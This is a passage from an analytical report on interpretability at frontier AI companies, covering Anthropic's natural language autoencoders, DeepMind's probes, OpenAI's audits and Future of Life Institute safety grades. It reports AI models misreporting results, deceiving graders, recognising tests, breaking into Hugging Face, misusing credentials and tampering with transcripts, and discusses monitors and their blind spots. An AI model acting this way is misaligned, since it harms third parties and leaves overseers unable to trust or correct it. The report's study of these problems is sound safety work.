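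To measure how often the model suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript. A grading model marked every explanation that referred to a test, and a transcript counted as showing test awareness if it had at least one marked explanation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%. By this measure, Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive actions in coding, although it never said so, and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% for real Claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

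False alarms add up quickly under such a rule. If the grader wrongly marked one explanation in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly mark

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts. The low rate on real conversations suggests that its errors are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. They may be more common on text that resembles a test, because the verbaliser is itself a copy of Claude and might recognise a benchmark that the target had not thought about. The researchers had no direct way to rule this out, since nobody can observe what a model believes. They instead rewrote tests to be more realistic, and the measured awareness fell as they had predicted. This is decent evidence that the method detects something real, though the exact percentages deserve less trust.

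The audit also examined a case of misreporting. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to its own answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. They then checked this account with circuit tracing. The graph contained features for "ends with 91" that were active while the model was still reading the problem, and these influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

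Researchers traced another fault to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic, Korean or another language. In one such conversation, explanations of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue in the text. The model appeared to keep treating the user as someone whose real language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They searched the data and found such examples.

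#### Auditing a model with a planted motive

In these cases the researchers didn't know the right answer in advance, so it is hard to say how often the method succeeds. Anthropic therefore also tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of strange habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An AI auditor had to find this motive. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used natural language autoencoders, even without the training data that had implanted the motive. With other tools, including other interpretability tools, it succeeded in less than 3%.

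This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The model was small, and its motive affected much of its behaviour. A rarer or better hidden fault would presumably be harder to find. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment.

The verbaliser's explanations can also be wrong, and they often include made-up details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the conversation. Researchers can catch these errors by checking the original text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. They therefore focus on themes and on claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, both of which proved more reliable, and confirm important findings with other methods.

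The amount of compute required was the other limit in May 2026. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 200 tokens each, explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 2 million tokens, compared with 10,000 for a sample of 50 positions. Anthropic considered the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Incident investigations and Anthropic's new priorities

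By the end of 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability to investigate misbehaviour outside its own simulations. Claude models had attacked real people and systems during cybersecurity tests and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. The UK's AI Security Institute described one case in October 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team has put considerable effort into investigating such incidents, because the key questions are often what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the situation influenced it.

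In the update of 3 December, he gives these investigations as one of the reasons for a change of direction. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and explaining how the parts interact, but a complete account had also proved difficult to produce. Over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

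Lindsey's other main reason is that a model's written reasoning may be getting less useful for monitoring it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and he also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

The update also reports progress since May. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools of this kind. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic is therefore still some distance from the goal in Amodei's essay, with 2027 a few weeks away. The update means that Anthropic no longer treats a full explanation of the network as the main route to that goal. It may still be pursuing the goal, since a company could detect most problems without a full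 explanation.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. On 1 December 2025, its mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team had found its own results and those of other groups disappointing. It thought most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, in large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length.

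Part of the difficulty is technical. Most of the older methods examine a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it picks each one partly at random. Google DeepMind's researchers note that editing one sentence of the reasoning may send the model in a different direction, so it is hard to isolate that sentence's effect. They had not found a satisfying way to reverse-engineer this process.

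The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also counted against the older approach. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few active features. Nanda and colleagues now think judging progress this way was a mistake, because they didn't know what a better score meant in practice. They learned more when they tried to use the features. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model, though they remained useful for open-ended discovery.

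The new approach starts with a concrete problem in AI safety and a proxy task, a smaller problem on which researchers can measure progress. One example is working out the hidden goal of a model that other researchers have trained to have one. The team tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail. Its example of how to do this was Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which used a steering vector to fix a set of tests that had stopped working, even though a steering vector is a crude tool that explains very little about the network.

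Some researchers disliked the change. One reader replying to the post argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Another, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the outcome was foreseeable. Nanda and colleagues' claim is about where the next researcher would do the most good. They do not claim that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or that everyone should stop, and the results they cite support their claim better than they would support abandoning the older work.

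The change makes Google DeepMind's investment harder to compare with other companies'. Its researchers say their work is now broader than mechanistic interpretability, and some of it doesn't involve a model's internals. For instance, they had language models read the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, and found unusual expressions of emotion and signs that the model recognised tests. This was useful work by an interpretability team, but it doesn't count towards this report's tests because it consisted of reading text.

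### Gemma tools and Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's best-known interpretability tools are for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, and in December 2025 it released a second collection for Gemma 3. The team's change of direction thus didn't end its work on sparse autoencoders. These tools have saved outside researchers a lot of computing. But Gemma models are much smaller than Gemini, Google's main product, and tools for Gemma are little evidence of how Google checks Gemini.

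Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are better evidence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes for detecting attempts to use the model for cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short prompts did badly on long ones, where a harmful request may be a few words among many thousands. The researchers designed new kinds of probe for long prompts and found that they also needed varied training data. Google has since used misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

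Probes suit this job because they reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway. Google DeepMind suggests them as the first layer of a larger system, in which a more expensive monitor examines only what the probe has flagged. If the probe costs $c_p$ per conversation, the second monitor costs $c_m$, and the probe flags a fraction $f$ of conversations, the average cost is

$$c_p + f\,c_m.$$

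If the second monitor uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the probe uses 0.001 and the probe flags 2% of conversations, the average is 0.021 units per conversation. That is about a fiftieth of the compute needed to run the second monitor on every conversation. However, conversations the probe misses never reach the second monitor. If the probe catches 90% of harmful conversations and the second monitor catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%.

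These probes meet the monitoring half of the release test. They check for people trying to misuse Gemini, but not for faults that preference training may have left in the model, which are the danger in the common account of AI safety. Google DeepMind also wants probes for deception and scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that the developer doesn't share. In December 2025 it described such probes as a research problem and warned that simple versions had serious conceptual difficulties.

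Google DeepMind was even more cautious about using models' internals to train them. Researchers have tried removing the directions for an unwanted concept while a model trains, so that it learns a solution that doesn't use them. They have also tried adding an unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards, so that training does less to teach the model the trait. Google DeepMind called this area exciting, but noted that such methods would require large changes to standard training systems and would have to work better than simply improving the data.

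### OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's published research easily passes the first test. OpenAI built the dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 that Sharkey and colleagues cite, and two studies from 2025 went further.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to be easier to interpret by forcing almost all of its weights to be zero, which left each neuron connected to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do a simple task, such as closing a piece of quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For several such tasks, they found a small circuit that could do the task alone, and the model failed without it. These sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and the ones in the study were tiny compared with OpenAI's products.

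The other study examined emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o to find what had changed inside the model. Several features had become more active, and the most important one corresponded to a toxic character of the sort that appears in fiction. Turning this feature up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down improved the behaviour of a misaligned one. A little further training on good examples also reversed the misalignment. The researchers suggested that developers could monitor such features during training to detect problems early.

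If OpenAI had adopted this suggestion for its products, it would have come close to passing the training test. But the study used models that researchers had spoiled on purpose, so it is only evidence of what the company could do. OpenAI has also lost some of the people who did this work. Dan Mossing, who led its mechanistic interpretability team in 2025, is now at Anthropic, where he helped develop natural language autoencoders.

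### How OpenAI checks its current models

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, written after the release of GPT-6.2, describes three approaches. Fixed tests check for known faults, such as bypassing restrictions or hiding obstacles from users. OpenAI also observes models in training and real use to see how they behave on a wider range of tasks. Finally, AI auditors with large amounts of computing power try to provoke failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

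None of these approaches uses activations. OpenAI's account of how it judges alignment is detailed, so the omission is fairly strong evidence that interpretability is not a regular part of the process. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI says it also relies on "controlled experiments" and other evidence that it doesn't list.

OpenAI comes closest to meeting the training test in its account of reinforcement learning. It tracks signs of misalignment throughout each run to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause it. If some of these signs came from probes, interpretability would directly inform a training decision, but OpenAI does not say that any do.

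OpenAI also handles evaluation awareness differently from Anthropic. It tries to make tests more realistic and compares their results with behaviour in production, rather than suppressing the awareness inside the model. In one study, models that often speculated about a test's purpose respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, because one would expect a model to behave better when it detects that it is being observed. Such comparisons can show whether a test predicts real behaviour, which steering alone cannot. They work less well for rare and severe failures, since a developer can't wait for those to happen in production.

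OpenAI differs most clearly from Anthropic in how incidents are investigated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The blogger Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. He searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either.

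A word count can miss work that a report describes in other terms, but the rest of Henry's account is consistent with the count. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers had no access to the model either. The written record may also have been unreliable, because the agents had looked into ways of altering their transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of those it evaluated. OpenAI concluded that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, and monitoring would have cost less than any study of activations, but it would not have told investigators why the agents acted as they did.

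### Goodfire

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times over the summer with Goodfire, a start-up that specialises in interpretability, while staff were trying to understand the security breaches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took part. He was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

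According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a senior OpenAI executive raised the possibility of buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or of some other commercial arrangement. Investors had valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, less than a quarter of that price. The talks reportedly ended without a sale because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

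On 17 November 2026 OpenAI and Goodfire announced a different arrangement, which made Goodfire one of four embedded assessors at OpenAI, along with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. According to IT之家, Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use their own platform to watch models during training, look into unexpected behaviour and help improve alignment. They will have deep access to internal models, including signals from inside the training process. They will focus mainly on what Goodfire calls model forensics, which uses a model's internal computations to find problems that ordinary monitoring may have missed. The results will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire says it will publish some of them over time.

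#### Whether bought-in work counts as investment

Paying Goodfire is an investment, and there is a good argument for treating it as equal to work by OpenAI's own staff. If a probe finds a fault in a model and OpenAI corrects the training data, users benefit equally, whoever built the probe. An outside specialist may also be more willing to report bad news than a team whose managers want to release the model. Goodfire has experience with many models, and OpenAI would need time to build a comparable group.

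One drawback for OpenAI is that Goodfire's researchers could leave when the agreement ends, taking with them the skill needed to use the tools and interpret the results. They are also free to sell the same service to OpenAI's competitors, which was the reason for refusing the sale. Another drawback is that Goodfire isn't fully independent, since it depends on OpenAI for access and hopes to have companies like OpenAI as customers.

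Outside work should therefore count in the tests of what happens to a model, but not in the tests of what a company can do itself. Goodfire's research cannot help OpenAI pass the research or tools tests, though OpenAI passes both anyway. If OpenAI used Goodfire's findings to delay a release or change its training, it would pass the corresponding test as fully as Anthropic would with its own staff. The failed offer counts in none of the four tests, though an acquisition would have counted in all of them. The $5 billion figure does suggest that OpenAI's leaders saw a gap in what the company could do and thought filling it was worth a great deal of money.

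The same standard applies to Anthropic, which put $1 million into Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up. The investment showed confidence in the field, but it was small compared with the cost of running a research team. Anthropic's results in the tests are based on its own work.

### Decisions that interpretability has changed

The clearest case of interpretability affecting training is Anthropic's discovery of the half-translated training examples behind Opus 4.6's habit of changing languages. This gave the company something specific to correct, and it never made the interpretability tool's output part of the reward. The case is only a partial pass because Anthropic has described how it found the cause in more detail than how it fixed the fault, and the fault was more a quality problem than a danger. Finding and fixing a dangerous fault in a similar way would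 be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic came close to such a case with Claude Mythos Preview. During one training task, the model used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, although the instructions forbade it, and then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The model did not explain this in its written output, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its activations reflected reasoning about a grader and how to mislead it. Anthropic learned from this that its training was rewarding, or at least provoking, attempts to deceive the grader. The published example is clearer evidence of the model's motive than of any change that followed.

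Interpretability has had a more visible effect on what Anthropic knew about its models before release than on its release decisions. The Sonnet 4.5 study raised the measured rate from a reassuring 0% to a more worrying 8%, and the company still released the model. Natural language autoencoders contributed to the audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but no interpretability finding stopped or delayed a release in any of the cases above. An 8% rate in artificial tests may not have justified a delay. But a check is of little use if no result would change the company's decision, and Anthropic has not said what rate would have been too high.

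Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini show that interpretability can change a product after its release. The probes affect which requests the system catches without changing the underlying model or its training. OpenAI has shown the least so far. It has described decisions to modify or pause training, and it has studied model internals, but it has not publicly connected the two. Goodfire's researchers could now make that connection, but whether anyone outside OpenAI learns of it will depend on which findings they publish.

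## What publication counts and safety-index grades show

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published about 90% of the technical safety papers that the Future of Life Institute counted for nine frontier developers between January 2023 and May 2026. They also received the highest grades in the institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. Both results suggest a wide gap between these three companies and the rest of the industry, but neither directly measures interpretability. The paper count includes every kind of research on extreme risks, and interpretability makes up only a small part of a grade.

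### The count of safety papers

The count includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI that people misuse or that pursues the wrong goals. Interpretability qualifies, as do methods for supervising models on tasks that people can't easily judge, tests for dangerous capabilities, ways of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and experiments on models that researchers deliberately made misaligned. The count excludes papers on hallucinations, research meant to make models more capable, and model cards. Published code, data and tools can count too, but companies almost always release these with a paper.

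Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list, which runs to July 2025, for AI Lab Watch, his project on the safety practices of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute extended the list to 31 May 2026 and added entries for xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
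| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |

The three leading companies' share of the total is

$$\frac{46 + 40 + 28}{127} = \frac{114}{127} \approx 90\%.$$

Their share was 100% in 2023, 85% in 2024, 93% in 2025 and 83% in the first five months of 2026. These changes are too small to show a trend, because the other six companies published only 13 papers over the whole period and a single paper can change a year's share by several percentage points. Meta's three papers in early 2026, after one in all of 2025, could be the start of a larger effort or a temporary increase.

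Within the leading group, Google DeepMind published the most in 2023, and OpenAI narrowly led in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic published 20 papers, more than the other two combined.

The order within this group is less certain than its combined share. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition listed 12 papers for Anthropic in 2023 and 7 for OpenAI in 2024. The edition a year later listed 7 and 12 respectively. The two numbers seem to have been swapped, perhaps through a copying error in one of the editions. If the older figures are right, Anthropic has 51 papers and OpenAI 23, but the total for the three companies is still 114.

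### How many of the papers are about interpretability

The institute's table does not divide the papers by subject, so Meta's nine papers and Alibaba's four are not evidence that either company studies its models' internals. A count of zero is more informative because, if the list is complete, a company with no safety papers has published no interpretability research aimed at extreme risks. It may still have studied a model's internals for another purpose, such as making the model faster.

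An older review did sort papers by subject, but only for the three leading companies. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. They read the posts on the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for titles with safety-related terms. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. They put each of the 80 papers they found in the category that fitted it best and used a language model to check their choices.

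| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Five other subjects | 11 | 14% |

The largest category covers attempts to make preference training work when people struggle to judge a model's answers, for instance by having AI judges apply written principles or having two models argue in front of a person. Together with mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network, it accounts for 50 of the 80 papers, or 63%. The common account of AI safety was therefore a fair summary of what these three companies were publishing at the time, though only of their research. Because each paper went into a single category, the figures don't show how often anyone used interpretability to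 check the results of preference training.

Interpretability papers were also unevenly spread among the three companies. Delaney and colleagues write that Anthropic produced 12 of the 17, but elsewhere they count 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, since corrected, that omitted some papers by mistake. Depending on which companies wrote the two extra papers, Anthropic produced between 12 and 14 of the 19, or roughly two thirds.

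If interpretability still made up 24% of the leading companies' safety research, about 27 of the 114 papers in the newer count would be about it. This estimate is very rough because the two counts follow different rules and the subjects have changed since 2024. For example, Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling models that might be misaligned, but this has since become an active field.

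### What the count leaves out

Whoever compiles such a list must judge which papers could plausibly help against extreme risks, and reasonable people will disagree about some. The rules also exclude places where companies report real interpretability work. For example, Anthropic's audits of new Claude models would not count if they appeared only in a system card, even though they are better evidence of how the company uses interpretability than another paper on a small model.

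Assigning papers to companies can also be difficult. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with no papers, noting that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, publishes safety research but doesn't formally do so for xAI. The joint paper on chain-of-thought monitoring by Korbak, Balesni and others could count once or three times in the three leading companies' combined total, depending on how the compilers treat shared work.

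The published rules do not mention language, so it is unclear whether the compilers would have found a paper that appeared only in Chinese. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their main technical reports in English, so this probably matters less than it seems. A more likely source of error is that people who closely follow American and British AI safety research may not know which authors and institutions to look for in China. They could easily miss a paper by Alibaba staff and university researchers that was published under the university's name.

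#### Unpublished and funded research

Companies also do research that they never publish. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons, such as keeping useful results from competitors or not wanting to spend time writing a paper, so they also considered companies' incentives to do each kind of research. They point out that secrecy affects some subjects more than others. A paper on defending a model against attack can help attackers, while interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish. A company would therefore have less reason to hide a large interpretability programme than a large programme on defences, and could use its interpretability papers to attract researchers.

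Paper counts can miss safety work, as they do with Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute counted no papers from the company but credited it with "proactive safety research built into products". Z.ai also told the institute that it analyses all internal use of its models for abnormal activity. This monitoring doesn't require looking at a model's activations, so it isn't evidence of unpublished interpretability research.

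Research that companies pay others to do is also missing. According to the index, Google DeepMind has a fund that gives outside researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, and mechanistic interpretability is one of its priorities. Anthropic pays and mentors researchers through a fellowship programme that includes interpretability. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to an alignment research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Future of Life Institute found no grant or mentoring programmes for outside safety researchers at the other six companies. Such funding does not pass the research test, but including it would widen the gap between the three leaders and the rest.

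#### Size and missing companies

Publication counts weight large and small projects equally and don't adjust for company size. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, is much larger than Anthropic, so similar numbers of papers may represent very different shares of each company's resources. Counts therefore don't show how high a priority each company gives interpretability.

Moonshot's absence from the table isn't evidence that it publishes no safety research, because the Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by their position on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although the company had no model near the top at the time.

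All these problems make the exact figures unreliable, but they would have to be severe to change the overall picture. Suppose that the compilers had missed 16 papers from companies outside the leading group, including Moonshot. That is more than the 13 they found. The leading companies' share would still be

$$\frac{114}{127 + 16} \approx 80\%.$$

The count is therefore strong evidence that three companies produce most of the safety research frontier developers publish, but much weaker evidence about how much interpretability research any one of them does.

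### How the index grades companies

The paper count is only a small part of the evidence behind the index's grades. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It sent this evidence to seven outside experts on AI research and governance, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. The experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain they were qualified to judge.

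Grades correspond to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. If reviewer $r$ gives a company the grade $g_{r,d}$ in domain $d$, and $R_d$ reviewers grade that domain, the company's overall score is

$$S = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{d=1}^{6} \left( \frac{1}{R_d} \sum_{r=1}^{R_d} g_{r,d} \right).$$

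The six domains have equal weight, but each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within them. One reviewer might base a grade in existential safety mainly on a company's published strategy, and another on its research. The institute says this draws on the reviewers' expertise but concedes that it makes the grades less consistent. Outsiders can't check how much the reviewers differed, because their individual grades are confidential.

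| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The numbers are more useful than the letters, because the institute appears to round scores down to the next grade. A D- begins at 0.7, so xAI's 0.65 is an F. OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the scorecard accordingly gives it a C, although the text of the index says C+. OpenAI had a C+ in December 2025 with a score of 2.31. Its apparent drop of a third of a grade was a change of only 0.03 points. If five reviewers grade a domain, one of them could cause a change of that size by lowering a single grade from a B to a C:

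$$\frac{1.0}{5 \times 6} \approx 0.03.$$

#### Existential safety

Companies did worst in existential safety, the domain closest to this report's subject, where the highest grade was a D+. The domain has four indicators: a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models that its own staff use, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy. According to the Future of Life Institute, these companies scored above the rest only because of their longer record of research and their support for researchers elsewhere. Publishing research therefore helped in this domain, but the reviewers evidently considered more than the number of papers. Google DeepMind received a lower grade than OpenAI despite publishing 12 more papers, and Meta received an F despite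 publishing nine.

The four companies with the most papers also have the four highest overall scores, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind swap places. This agreement is less significant because the reviewers had the paper counts when they graded. Publishing a lot about safety work is also likely to raise both measures, so a company that publishes less could rank lower on both even if it is equally careful.

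### The gap between third and fourth place

Google DeepMind has ranked third in each of the last three editions of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, clearly ahead of the fourth-placed company each time. The institute published the first of these editions in July 2025 and the second in December.

| Edition | Third place | Fourth place | Gap | Reviewers | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
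| July 2025 | Google DeepMind, 1.76 | xAI, 1.23 | 0.53 | 6 | 33 |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2.08 | xAI, 1.17 | 0.91 | 8 | 35 |
| July 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2.01 | Meta, 1.32 | 0.69 | 7 | 37 |

The gap grew in December mainly because Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.32. It shrank again in July 2026, when Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and moved from sixth place to fourth. The institute changed the panel and the indicators every time, which may explain part of each shift. Three editions are too few to establish a trend, but the divide between the three leaders and the other companies has lasted at least a year despite these changes.

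The scores of the five companies below the top three in the index have diverged. In December 2025 they all scored between 0.98 and 1.17. Seven months later, they ranged from 0.47 for DeepSeek to 1.32 for Meta. DeepSeek had lost 0.55 points and xAI 0.52. Treating "the rest of the industry" as a single group is therefore misleading, at least on the practices these grades cover.

Interpretability probably does not explain these movements. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and a reward scheme for people who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. Its criticisms of xAI included gaps in testing for dangerous capabilities and the lack of a meaningful safety team. The 2026 edition also had two new indicators, on serious incidents and on military use. The reviewers failed xAI in that domain, citing reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to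 generate sexual abuse images of children.

### How much interpretability can affect a grade

Reviewers are free to choose their own weights, so nobody can calculate exactly how much interpretability contributes to a score. Equal weights give a rough idea. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in one of six domains, which makes it

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{24}$$

of the total. If a company improved from an F to an A+ on this indicator and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise by

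$$\frac{4.3}{24} \approx 0.18.$$

Interpretability is one part of technical safety research. If it made up 24% of the indicator, the same share as in the papers that Delaney and colleagues reviewed, the largest possible gain would be about 0.04 points. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than that between the last two editions, but that drop doesn't show that the company abandoned its interpretability research.

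If reviewers based their entire existential safety grade on interpretability, it would be worth up to a sixth of 4.3, or 0.72 points. There is no sign that they did, and some of them questioned relying on it as a main safety strategy. The Future of Life Institute mentions interpretability in only one of its recommendations to the nine companies, where it asks Anthropic to take prevention just as seriously. The institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to do more safety research but did not specify what kind.

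The grades also limit how much of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta could come from research. If the institute rounds domain scores down as it does overall ones, Google DeepMind's D in existential safety means a score of at least 1.0 and less than 1.3, and Meta's F means less than 0.7, so the difference is between 0.3 and 1.3 points. Averaged across the six domains, that difference contributes between 0.05 and 0.22 points to the overall gap of 0.69, so at least two thirds of the gap must come from the other five domains. Meta was furthest behind in information sharing, with a D+ against a B-, and in current harms, with a D- against a C.

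A company could do well in most of the index without any interpretability research. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with several outside testers, neither of which requires examining a model's activations. An excellent interpretability team would do little to raise the grade of a company that had no safety framework and published nothing about its tests. A grade is a reasonable summary of how a company handles safety overall, but readers can't tell from it whether the company passes any of the five tests for interpretability.

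### Survey answers and Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on public documents and a 35-question survey. It says it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little, and it has to assume that what companies report is true. It also counts answering the survey as one of the ten indicators for information sharing. With equal weights, that indicator adds at most 4.3/60, or about 0.07 points. A company that stays silent can lose more than that if reviewers have nothing to credit in the other domains.

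Some changes in the scores fit this explanation. xAI answered the survey for the December 2025 edition and Meta did not. For the July 2026 edition, Meta answered and xAI did not, and Meta's score rose while xAI's fell. But DeepSeek answered neither survey, and its score fell further than xAI's. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic became more transparent in December by completing the survey, yet its overall score rose by only 0.03. Answering may help a company whose practices are otherwise hard to see, but it can't account for most of the differences in scores.

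Comparisons with Chinese companies are also difficult because, as the Future of Life Institute warned in 2025, its grades cover self-governance and public disclosure, which are much less customary in Chinese business than in the West. Chinese companies also have more binding rules to follow, including requirements to register their algorithms, submit to security assessments before releasing a model and label AI-generated content. A Chinese company may do these things because the law requires it and see no reason to publish anything, which leaves graders with less evidence than they would have for an American company that does them voluntarily and describes them in a policy document.

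To correct for this, the institute now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. This seems to have helped the companies in some cases. The institute says Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect the regulations they operate under rather than their own safety leadership. The panel also includes Yi Zeng, who directs a government-backed AI safety institute in Beijing and should be familiar with the Chinese rules.

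The legal argument is weaker for existential safety. In this domain, the institute's summary lists only general guidance, such as a government framework that calls for keeping AI under human control, and no binding Chinese laws or voluntary technical standards. No Chinese regulation requires companies to look for deception inside their models or to do equivalent work that the index does not capture. Different customs may explain why a Chinese company publishes no safety framework, but they are a poor explanation for a lack of interpretability papers, since Chinese developers readily publish detailed papers on how they train their models.

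### Mistral

Mistral, the only European company in the index, appeared for the first time and had the lowest score. It received an F in every domain except information sharing, where it got a D-. The Future of Life Institute found no safety papers from the company, no safety framework, no strategy for existential risk and no public plan for monitoring the models its staff use. Its models also performed poorly on safety benchmarks, and reviewers said its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI.

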